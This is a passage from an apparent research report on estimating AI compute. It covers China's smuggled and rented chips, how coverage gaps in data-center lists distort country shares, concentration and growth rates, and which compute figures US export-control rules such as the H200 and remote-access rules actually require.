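Journalists found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, but how many chips each one sold is very uncertain. Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller, with a higher limit for the months in 2025 when the United States also blocked sales of the H20. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

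Epoch AI then took a weighted average of the two estimates, which narrowed the interval. Some of that narrowing may be unjustified, because several cases appear in the evidence for both methods, so a misleading report could push both estimates in the same direction.

Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because it assumes that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's fast Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips but 47% more compute. Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after a single news story about the Supermicro case.

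Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling banned chips isn't illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide a shipment than the exporter does. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as in the Supermicro case, it would add up to about 180,000 H100e.

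This fits the central estimate but can't confirm it. Customs agencies' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. Some of the chips may also belong to cases already in Epoch AI's database, so adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could count them twice.

Most of the AI servers shipped to Malaysia probably stayed there. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone. At that rate, the two-year gap in the customs records equals less than two months of shipments. But C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, concluded that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low, because it covered only six months of government records and included only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

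### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total, with a median of about 1 million H100e and an interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria started with clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, most importantly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria then added ranges for other data centers in Asia, Europe and the United States, based on reports and tender documents, and applied a multiplier, which is largely a guess, to account for undiscovered rentals.

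Individual deals are often small compared with the total. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e, so reaching 1 million would take 27 such deals. If the estimate is right, large dedicated clusters, especially in Southeast Asia, must therefore account for much of it.

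These rental arrangements are generally legal, so there are few indictments to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no customer caps apply to renting, even for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that cloud companies don't publish how much compute their Chinese customers use. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies for a figure, but none would give one.

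Epoch AI's list may include some of the data centers involved, but it counts each one under the country where it is located. Better coverage of Malaysia would therefore add compute to the list without revealing more about China's use of it.

Sources also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk argues that delays in sending data over long distances probably keep Chinese companies from using them for large training runs. A reader commented on the article that distance shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader's point about distance seems stronger if all the chips for a training run are in one place, because they exchange data mainly with each other rather than with China. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest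 models.

### Whether hidden compute could close the gap

The upper ends of these ranges would change how China compares with individual companies. If smugglers had brought in 1.6 million H100e, that would have been most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's upper figure of 4.8 million is about as much as Google owned, and its central figure of 2.8 million is more than Amazon or Meta owned.

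H100e also understates how well China's H20s can serve AI models. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100e. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e, though a fair comparison would also adjust the American chips.

Still, hidden compute looks too small to close the gap with American companies as a group. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times ChinaTalk's upper figure for China. ChinaTalk's figure also includes some chips that Chinese companies rent from the hyperscalers. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close.

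China's official totals support this conclusion. They rose by 54% from December 2025 to July 2026, but the world total would have risen by about 75% in that time if it had kept growing 2.6-fold a year. China's share would then have fallen from 8% to 7%, even if none of the official increase came from better counting.

Domestic production is unlikely to reverse this soon. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it obtained domestically.

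Renting chips abroad could increase Chinese companies' compute faster, because it depends on how many chips Nvidia sells to the rest of the world, not how many reach China. Vendors probably delivered 16 to 20 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of that, they would gain 1.6 to 2.0 million H100e, about as much as all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025.

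## How uneven coverage changes shares, concentration and growth rates

China had 15% of the compute on Epoch AI's older GPU Clusters list but has 1.5% on its newer AI Data Centers list, where the four known Chinese sites have about 250,000 of roughly 17 million H100e. China's real share can't have fallen that much in less than two years, so most of the difference must come from which sites are on each list.

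### Listed shares and true shares

With overall coverage written out as a sum over all groups, the formula for a group's listed share is:

listed share of A = (true share of A × coverage of A) ÷ (sum of true share × coverage over all groups)

The table works through an invented example.

| | United States | China | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Coverage | 55% | 10% | 20% | |
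| Listed compute, as a share of the world's | 44% | 1% | 2% | 47% |
| Listed share | 94% | 2% | 4% | 100% |

On this list, the United States has 44 times as much compute as China, but the true ratio is 8. The list's overall coverage is 47%, almost the same as the published 46%, so an error this large is consistent with the published figure.

An analyst who has an independent estimate of the true share can run the calculation backwards:

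relative coverage of A = [listed share ÷ (1 − listed share)] ÷ [true share ÷ (1 − true share)]

The result is the likelihood that A's compute is on the list, divided by the likelihood for everyone else's. If China's true share was 5% and its listed share was 15%, Chinese compute was about 3.4 times as likely to be on the list as other compute, since (15/85) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 3.4. The table gives this ratio for both lists and for several true shares within the range of published estimates.

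| China's true share | Relative coverage on the older list (15%) | Relative coverage on the newer list (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| 8% | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| 14% | 1.1 | 0.09 |

In every row, the older list overstates China's share and the newer one understates it, so the bias can go in either direction even when the same organization compiles both lists. The older list included much smaller clusters. It also missed nearly all of Google's TPUs, which raised everyone else's share.

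The figure of 3.4 probably exaggerates the bias, because the 5% is a share by owner and the 15% a share by location.

China's share also depends on the unit. Pilz and colleagues calculated the 15% in 16-bit operations, in which the listed American systems had 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones. In H100e, the ratio was 7.7 (850,000 against 110,000), which would put China's share at about 10%. If the true share was 8%, Chinese compute was then only 1.3 times as likely to be on the list as compute elsewhere, not twice as likely. But the 10% may be too low, because the conversion to H100e uses the lowest-precision format that a system's chips support. Chinese announcements often omit the chip type, so the conversion may understate the performance of some Chinese systems.

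Pilz and colleagues considered their country shares reliable because they had checked the Chinese data against IDC's estimate of China's total, but that check can't rule out a listed share for China twice as large as the true one. By that check, the list covered 20% of Chinese performance at the end of 2024, while it covered 10% to 20% of the world's. If it covered 20% of the world's, China's 15% share of the list needs no correction, but if it covered 10%, China's true share was 7.5%.

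### How a few systems can move a share

One large system can also change every country's share of a small list. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) includes a monthly series of listed capacity by country, taken from GPU Clusters. Between April and May 2022, American capacity rose by two-thirds and China's share fell from 33% to 25%, even though Chinese capacity grew slightly. China's share had reached about 40% at the start of that year, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether this was real or a result of low coverage.

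People who use the same list can also get different answers. The Federal Reserve (2025) put the American share at 74% and the Chinese share at 14%, using data through July 2025. The shares calculated from the monthly series for the same month are 69% and 18%. Neither publication explains the difference. Rounding may contribute, because Epoch AI says the public version of the list gives each Chinese system's performance to only one significant figure. That can change a system's value by up to a third.

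A figure's coverage note tends to get lost as others repeat the figure. The Federal Reserve's 2025 text describes the 74% as a share of global high-end AI compute and mentions the list's 10% to 20% coverage only in a note to the chart. A report by White House economists, as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), put the American share of "the world's AI compute capacity" at about 74% in May 2025. The date and the number match GPU Clusters. The figure may well be about right, since customs and production records give an estimate of 72%, but those records are better evidence for it than the list is.

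Some conclusions hold even when coverage is heavily biased. On the older list, the public sector's share fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, but Pilz and colleagues believe the list covers government systems much better than company ones. If public systems were twice as likely as company systems to be listed throughout, their true share fell from about 43% to about 8%. Both corrected shares are lower, but the public sector still lost most of its share. The trend would be in doubt only if the relative coverage of public and company systems had changed greatly over the six years.

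### Concentration

Two common measures of concentration are the combined share of the five largest owners and the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all owners' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 if one company owns everything and close to zero if thousands of small companies share ownership.

A list that omits small owners makes the large ones look more dominant. If the missing owners hold a share m of the world's compute and the list covers everyone else equally well:

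listed top-five share = true top-five share ÷ (1 − m)

listed Herfindahl index ≈ true index ÷ (1 − m)²

The table treats Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025 as the true shares and compares them with two hypothetical lists. One omits China and the smaller owners, which together hold 22% of the total. The other includes every owner but covers 25% of Google's compute and 50% of everyone else's.

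| | Ownership estimates | List without small owners and China | List with poor coverage of Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's share | 25% | 32% | 14% |
| Top-five share | 71% | 91% | 67% |
| Herfindahl index | about 1,250 | about 2,060 | about 1,020 |

Leaving out small owners raises the concentration index by 64% but the top-five share by only 28%, because the index squares each owner's share. Poor coverage of the largest owner lowers both measures, and would also make Microsoft appear to be the largest owner.

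A similar reversal occurred on the older list, which put Meta ahead of Microsoft. Pilz and colleagues compared the Nvidia chips it recorded for eight large companies at the end of 2024 with public estimates of what those companies owned. Microsoft had an estimated 475,000 to 855,000 chips and Meta 350,000, but the list recorded 118,000 for Microsoft and 149,000 for Meta. Among the eight companies, the Herfindahl index was about 1,600 by the public estimates (using the middle of Microsoft's range) and 3,400 on the list. The researchers published no breakdown by company because they thought it would be too sensitive to such gaps.

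Gaps in coverage can also distort measures of concentration across countries. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses the Top500 ranking as a proxy for national computing capacity and finds that four countries had 74% of the total in 2023, but Chinese owners had stopped submitting systems the year before. If China is one of the four and its missing machines equal a tenth of the listed capacity, the four countries' true share is 76%. The error could be larger if the missing machines pushed China out of the top four.

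Missing owner names create a smaller version of this problem. In late November 2026, ten of the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list had no named chip owner. Analysts who drop those sites assume their owners resemble the named ones, while those who group them under a single "unknown" owner may be counting a large company that doesn't exist. Calculating the index both ways, and once more with the sites assigned to the largest owner, would show how much the choice matters.

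### Growth rates

Growth on a list combines real growth with changes in coverage:

listed growth = true growth × (coverage at the end ÷ coverage at the start)

The AI Data Centers database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025 and 46% in December 2026. Even if no one had installed any new chips in that time, this rise in coverage would have tripled the listed total.

When a list comes to cover a larger share of the world's compute, its total grows by the growth in the world's stock multiplied by the growth in that share. In November 2025, Epoch AI listed 2.5 million H100e at 13 sites. Thirteen months later, it listed about 17 million. Comparing the two snapshots would show nearly sevenfold growth, although the world's running compute had grown only about 2.8-fold.

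Over short periods, the comparison gives absurd growth rates. The list gained 0.6 gigawatts of IT power in three days in late November 2026, and at that rate it would grow more than a hundredfold in a year. Part of the rise came from new estimates for existing sites, such as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI raised from 1,112,000 to 1,475,000 H100e. A snapshot changes when researchers process new evidence, which may be weeks after the chips started running.

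A backfilled series avoids much of this error. The compilers take the current list and estimate how much compute each site had at earlier dates. If they discover in September 2026 that a site opened in March 2025, they count it from March 2025, so adding it doesn't create a jump in September 2026.

However, backfilling doesn't make coverage constant. The table shows Epoch AI's dated history of 56 sites back to January 2025 alongside the snapshots, using the same assumptions about the world's running compute as before.

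| | January 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute running | 6.1 million H100e | 13.7 million | 31.3 million |
| Snapshots | – | 2.5 million | about 13.8 million |
| Backfilled series (56 sites) | 0.43 million | 3.1 million | 9.8 million (forecast) |
| Coverage of the backfilled series | 7% | 23% | 31% |

From November 2025 to September 2026, the world's compute grew 2.3-fold, while the backfilled series grew 3.2-fold and the snapshots 5.5-fold. The backfilled series was closer to the world's growth over that period, but between January and November 2025 the backfilled series grew about sevenfold while the world's compute slightly more than doubled.

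The series starts so low partly because the list leaves out most buildings from before 2024, and partly because its size threshold favors sites that are still growing. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the threshold of roughly 100 megawatts applies to a site's size at full buildout. A site with 20 megawatts today qualifies if its owner is expanding it to 200, while a finished site of 50 megawatts usually doesn't, at least in the United States.

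The series is also incomplete for future years, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started. This limits most of its future coverage to two or three years. If the listed total flattens in 2029, that is probably because builders haven't yet started building the sites that would open then.

A small list with steady coverage can give a more accurate growth rate than a large one with rising coverage. The Federal Reserve's backfilled series from GPU Clusters, which covers only 10% to 20% of the world's compute, grew 3.9-fold during 2024 and 2.7-fold in the year to July 2025. Estimates of recent growth from chip sales, which don't depend on any list of sites, range from 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year.

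Even that list had unstable coverage of individual countries. This table shows Pilz and colleagues' check of the list against IDC's totals for China. Performance is in EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second) at 16-bit precision.

| Year | On the list | IDC's total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
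| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

In 2024, listed Chinese performance grew 3.5-fold, while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold. The list's coverage doubled that year, which doubled the apparent growth factor. The error in annual growth is much smaller over a longer period because a change in coverage is spread over more years. From 2020 to 2024, listed performance grew 1.93-fold a year, while IDC's total grew 1.76-fold a year.

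Missing values can have the same effect as missing sites. The Federal Reserve's table has no figure for China from January to June 2025. Adding up the other columns would make the world's capacity appear to fall by 22% in January and jump by 45% in July.

### The largest site

Low coverage distorts the record for the largest single data center much less, because the record depends only on whether the list includes the largest site. With a list that covered just 26% of the world's compute, Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The missing 74% would matter only if it included a site larger than the largest one listed. Such a site is hard to hide, and Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first.

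A past forecast supports this. When the list had only 13 sites and covered about 15% of the world's compute, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. In late November 2026, the list had 99 sites and Colossus 2 was the largest, with 1.475 million H100e. The two databases also agree that Colossus 1 held the record in March 2025, with 200,000 chips of the H100 generation.

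Still, Epoch AI expects that its series of record-holders is missing at least one site, perhaps a large facility outside the United States. The effect on the growth rate depends on when that site held the record. The listed record rose from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, which is 3.5-fold a year from end to end. If an unlisted site already had 120,000 H100e in August 2024, growth was only 2.8-fold a year. An unlisted record-holder from the middle of the period wouldn't change the end-to-end rate, and would change a fitted trend only slightly.

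Errors in the estimates for individual sites matter more for the record, the size of the largest site, than for totals, because they can't cancel out in a sum. When Epoch AI randomly varied each site's size and opening date in 1,000 simulations, the record's growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1-fold at the 95th. Choosing the maximum also favors sites whose estimates happen to be too high. This is unlikely to affect which site currently ranks first, because the leader is well ahead, but the estimates for the third-, fourth- and fifth-largest sites in late November (818,000, 770,000 and 769,000 H100e) are too close to establish their true order.

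Measuring the record in megawatts removes the uncertainty about chips. Epoch AI reports that the record in megawatts has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The remaining growth in the compute record, a factor of 1.4 a year, comes from chips that deliver more operations per watt.

The size of the largest data center is a poor guide to total compute, and even its share depends on how much of the world's compute a list covers. Colossus 2 has more than 8% of the compute on Epoch AI's list but only about 4% of the world's.

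### Scaling up and weighting

The simplest correction is to divide every group's listed compute by overall coverage. Pilz and colleagues suggested something like this when they wrote that each country's true capacity was probably 5 to 10 times the listed amount. For China, that gives 0.55 to 1.1 million H100e, a range that includes the estimate of about 730,000 based on IDC's total. The correction works badly for the companies. The list had only 8,000 of Google's estimated 170,000 H100s, and it had none of Amazon's or Apple's, so their corrected totals would still be zero.

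Dividing by one number also leaves every share unchanged, which is correct only if the missing compute is distributed like the listed compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes a parallel case in data on AI models. Of 62 models, 43 had an estimate of training compute, including all 35 with openly available weights but only 8 of the 27 closed models. An average over the 43 would mostly describe open models. Data center operators also differ in what they disclose, for similar commercial reasons.

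Weighting by known totals is better. An analyst scales each owner's sites up to that owner's estimated total and then adds up the results by country:

compute in country A = sum over owners of (owner's total ÷ owner's listed compute) × (owner's listed compute in A)

Suppose hyperscalers own 14 million H100e and everyone else owns 6 million. A list covers 5 million of the hyperscalers' H100e, of which 90% are in the United States, and 1 million of the others', of which 40% are. The American share of the list is 82%. Weighting each group by the total compute it owns lowers that share to 75%.

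This weighting works only if an owner's listed sites resemble its unlisted ones, and CoreWeave's probably don't. At the end of 2025, its sites in Øvrebø, Norway, and Denton, Texas, had an estimated 51,000 and 40,000 H100e, respectively. An analyst who used only these two sites would multiply both figures by about nine and place 56% of CoreWeave's compute in Norway. Grouping CoreWeave with other neoclouds would give a more stable result, but would require assuming that they all build in similar places.

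The owner totals are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates them for the largest American cloud companies, xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. About a sixth of the world's compute belongs to owners with no individual total. The estimates also rely on analysts' public research, and Epoch AI warns that they don't replace proprietary data. SpaceX's total comes from the site list, so its weight is close to 1 whatever its true total is.

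Weighting works least well for earlier years, because the Epoch AI sales data behind the totals start in different years for different chip designers. A growth rate calculated across one of those start dates would include growth that comes only from adding a designer to the data. Epoch AI therefore reports the hyperscalers' combined share only from early 2024, when it was 63%. Some of the rise to 71% since then could still reflect better coverage, since the data omit Amazon's own chips from before 2024. Those chips were slow, so the effect is probably small.

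Analysts can also use national totals from customs records as weights to estimate quantities that the records don't show, such as how much of the world's compute is at very large sites. An analyst who only wants national shares can use the customs-based figures from Epoch AI directly.

### Worst-case bounds and sensitivity tables

Worst-case bounds require no assumption about where the missing compute is, because they give a group either none of it or all of it:

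lowest share = coverage × listed share

highest share = coverage × listed share + (1 − coverage)

With 46% coverage, a group with 5% of the listed compute could have from 2% to 56% of the world's. Coverage is uncertain, so the table also gives the range at both ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

| Coverage | Lowest true share | Highest true share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| 46% | 2.3% | 56.3% |
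| 79% | 4.0% | 25.0% |

These bounds are often too wide to be useful. At 46% coverage, they can't be used to show that a country has most of the world's compute, because even a country with every listed site would be guaranteed only 46%. If the older list's coverage was 15%, its American share of 74% was compatible with a true share anywhere between 11% and 96%.

The extremes are also implausible. For a group to have 56% of the world's compute but only 5% of the list, the list would have to include every chip outside the group and just 4% of those inside it. Other evidence can rule out much of the range. The five hyperscalers probably own about half of the unlisted compute, or about 28% of the world's compute. If none of that belongs to the group, its highest possible share falls from 56% to about 28%.

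A sensitivity table is a middle option between giving a single corrected figure and giving the worst case. The table below starts from the invented list at the beginning of this section, in which the United States had 94%, China 2% and others 4%. Each cell gives the corrected American and Chinese shares under a different assumption about relative coverage.

| | Others covered as well as the US | Others covered a third as well |
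|---|---|---|
| China covered as well as the US | US 94%, China 2% | US 86%, China 2% |
| China covered a fifth as well | US 86%, China 10% | US 80%, China 9% |
| China covered a tenth as well | US 79%, China 18% | US 73%, China 17% |

The United States has a large majority in every cell of the table, so its majority doesn't depend on the exact coverage rates. China's share varies ninefold, almost entirely because of the coverage rate assumed for China. China's official totals suggest that Epoch AI's newer list covers about a tenth of Chinese compute, compared with 46% of the world's, so the middle row is probably the closest to the real list.

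## What governance decisions ask of compute totals

A coverage gap matters to a policymaker only if filling it could change a decision. Often it couldn't, either because every plausible estimate leads to the same choice or because the choice depends on information that lists of data centers don't include.

### The American lead over China

US officials who set export controls need to know how much compute Chinese developers can use compared with American developers. Epoch AI's current list of sites is a poor guide to this because it covers so little of China's compute.

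Chip production is a better starting point. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, multiplies the number of chips that Nvidia and Huawei make by each chip's performance. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, which it calls "aggressive". Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The 2025 assumption no longer looks very aggressive, because it implies about 620,000 H100e, only 18% more than Epoch AI's central estimate.

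Comparing chip production shows whether China could replace American chips, but not how much compute Chinese developers have. Domestic chips make up only about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, and the rest are imported, smuggled or rented abroad. The United States is still clearly ahead. If it has 72% of the world's compute and China has 14%, the highest of the estimates of China's share by H100e, the United States has about five times as much.

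China's total matters more for judging the effect of a particular export. McGuire considers sales of 3 million H200s in 2026, which would slightly more than double China's compute on ChinaTalk's central estimate. Across ChinaTalk's range, the increase would be from 63% to 167%.

McGuire also calculates that four Chinese companies could each use 750,000 of these chips to build a data center about three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. That comparison is out of date, because Colossus 2 now has almost twice as much compute as each of those data centers would have. The comparison depends on the size of the largest site, which is roughly accurate even in incomplete lists.

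### The H200 rule

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, replaced its presumption of denial for H200 exports with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200's TPP is about 15,800.

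Two of the conditions concern supply for American customers. Under one, the TPP exported to China and Macau may be "no more than 50 percent" of the TPP that American customers have received for domestic use. Both amounts refer to the same product, so exports may total at most half as many chips as those customers have received. The count runs from the first commercial shipment in the United States to the license application.

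The other condition is that exports must not delay any American order for the applicant's advanced chips or divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

Neither condition refers to the world's compute or a country's share of it. Applicants supply the data, which BIS can check by any method it chooses. Nvidia may still have to ask its customers where the chips ended up, because many go first to server assemblers in Taiwan.

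Outsiders have to estimate the cap. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips sold by the end of 2025. It assumes that roughly half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States:

2.1 million × 75% × 50% ≈ 787,500 chips

Each percentage point of the American share changes the cap by 10,500 chips, so a share of 65% would give a cap of about 680,000. The assumption about H200s matters at least as much. If they made up only 40% of Hopper sales, the cap would be 645,000.

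These differences haven't mattered so far, because exports have stayed well below any of these figures. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that few chips had arrived even though more Chinese buyers had licenses. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. At the reported price of $27,000 per chip, that is about 89,000 chips, or 11% of IFP's estimated cap.

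On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that these shipments had stopped, but she didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) also reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company has left Chinese data center sales out of its next quarterly forecast.

The condition on American supply is harder to judge than the cap. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would take chips from American customers. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that few customers still wanted them at the going price.

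IFP found strong evidence that making new H200s would take capacity from American customers, because chip factories and memory makers were sold out. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 needs eight, so each new H200 could mean 0.75 fewer B200s. With speeds in trillions of operations per second, the compute lost for each unit that China gains is:

0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

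This is a maximum, because it assumes that memory makers can't increase output at all. To test the condition properly, BIS would need Nvidia's order books, prices and delivery times, as well as TSMC's capacity data, but a complete list of the world's data centers would hardly help.

BIS also has to use the data it gets. The rule doesn't set out a method for deciding whether exports divert supply. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

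### Remote access and customer identification

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In a report earlier in 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called on Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict cloud access the same way it restricts exports. The committee's main example was ByteDance, which was reportedly deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud.

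The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already provide such access must get a license within 90 days to continue.

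Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a TPP of 12 million. Dividing this by the TPP of an H100 gives the threshold in H100e:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100e

That is a little more than four racks of GB200s. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia would exceed it more than a hundredfold.

To apply this rule, BIS needs to know how much compute each restricted company rents at each data center. Public lists don't show this. Epoch AI's database doesn't name a user for every site, and even a named main user may share the site with others. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100e at a site with 100,000 without changing the site's entry. Raising coverage from 46% to 100% wouldn't provide the missing rental data.

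Cloud companies can fill this gap if they identify their customers and their customers' parent companies. They may also have to know what their customers are doing, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. The same chip could therefore need a license when ByteDance uses it to train a language model but not when ByteDance uses it to recommend videos.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1 million H100e in total. That figure helps predict the rule's effects because it indicates how much compute Chinese developers could lose. It can't be used to predict how many licenses BIS will have to review, since a million H100e could be in ten large clusters or a thousand small ones.

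National totals by location don't match the law's categories for chip sales either. In guidance published in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that selling advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent requires a license. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia, although a table by location counts its chips as Malaysian.

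### Registration thresholds

Small sites matter far more for a rule that requires owners to register their chips. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement that would place clusters of more than 16 H100e under monitoring. Two ordinary servers, each with eight H100s, reach that limit.

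The table compares this threshold with the thresholds in other rules and lists. The conversions from megawatts assume that a site uses all its IT power for GB200s.

| Rule or list | Minimum size | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | Over 16 H100e | 16 |
| EU energy reporting | 0.5 MW | 600 |
| US remote-access rule | Over 12 million TPP for restricted companies | 760 |
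| GPU Clusters database | 1,000 H100s | 1,000 |
| Proposed US energy survey | 1 MW | 1,200 |
| US register of large electricity users | 50 MW | 60,000 |
| AI Data Centers database (US sites) | Roughly 100 MW when complete | 120,000 |

An agency that registers clusters needs to know how many there are, and the share of compute covered is a poor guide to that number. Suppose that 1% of the roughly 38 million H100e running worldwide is in clusters of 100 H100e each. That would be about 3,800 clusters, and a list that left out all of them could still cover 99% of the world's compute.

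Very low thresholds serve a purpose because a patient developer can do a lot with a small cluster. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A cluster of 758 H100s, which just reaches the US threshold for remote access, could perform the same number in 19 days.

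A rule that applied only to sites above 500,000 H100e would be much easier to enforce with public data, because sites that size are hard to miss. The missing half of the world's compute wouldn't prevent such a rule from working, although a regulator should still check its list of sites against electricity records.

The definition of a site could cause more trouble. Epoch AI groups buildings by distance, while the US remote-access rule combines data centers that share workloads and data over a network, however far apart they are. A developer could split a cluster into sites that each fall below a distance-based threshold but together exceed a network-based one.

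### Unlisted and hidden compute

The 54% of the world's AI compute missing from Epoch AI's database isn't secret. Hyperscalers probably own at least half of it. The owners know what they have, local utilities supply the power, and customers may be able to rent the chips from a public website. Some of the missing compute is in older buildings that the database excludes by design, and a site can also be missing because researchers haven't processed the evidence yet.

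Hidden compute is compute that someone conceals from the authorities. Smuggled chips are the clearest example, and Epoch AI's central estimate for them is about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025. Treating the whole coverage gap as hidden would exaggerate the problem many times over. It could also lead a government to spend money on satellite surveillance when it could require owners to report their compute.

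The opposite mistake is to assume that compute doesn't exist if nobody has published evidence of it. McGuire wrote that there was no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. That may have been true, but public evidence is weakest for sites whose owners would want to avoid attention.

### Sample shares quoted as world shares

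National strategies often cite a country's share of the world's compute but tend to leave out the source's limits. For example, White House economists put the United States' share at 74%, which matches the figure in GPU Clusters.

IFP likewise writes that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, without mentioning a sample. The number could come from GPU Clusters or another source, such as the customs and production records that give 72%. IFP uses similar figures to estimate the H200 cap and to argue that scarce factory capacity would otherwise serve Americans. If the true share were 65%, the cap would be 13% lower, but the argument about factory capacity would be only slightly weaker.

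The American share of all AI chips may not apply to a single chip model, such as the H200. Before 2026, Nvidia couldn't legally sell H200s to China, which would raise the American share of H200s above the share for all AI chips. Sales to new cloud companies in Europe and Asia would lower it.

Reports can also repeat production figures without their caveats. The House committee's report, for example, gives the US government's estimate of about 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 without noting that the estimate may leave out chips with imported parts.

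The choice of estimate could directly affect policy. The committee supports the SCALE Act, a bill that would set limits on chip exports to China based on China's production capacity. If Congress allowed exports equal to a fixed percentage of Chinese production, using the government's estimate instead of Epoch AI's would cut the limit by more than two-thirds.

Many national strategies don't require knowing the country's share of world compute. A government that wants its universities to be able to train models domestically needs to know how many chips they can rent in the country and at what price. The OECD's survey of cloud regions provides part of this information by recording where training chips are available. A country's access could improve every year while its share fell, because the world total is growing so fast.

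### Proposals for better data

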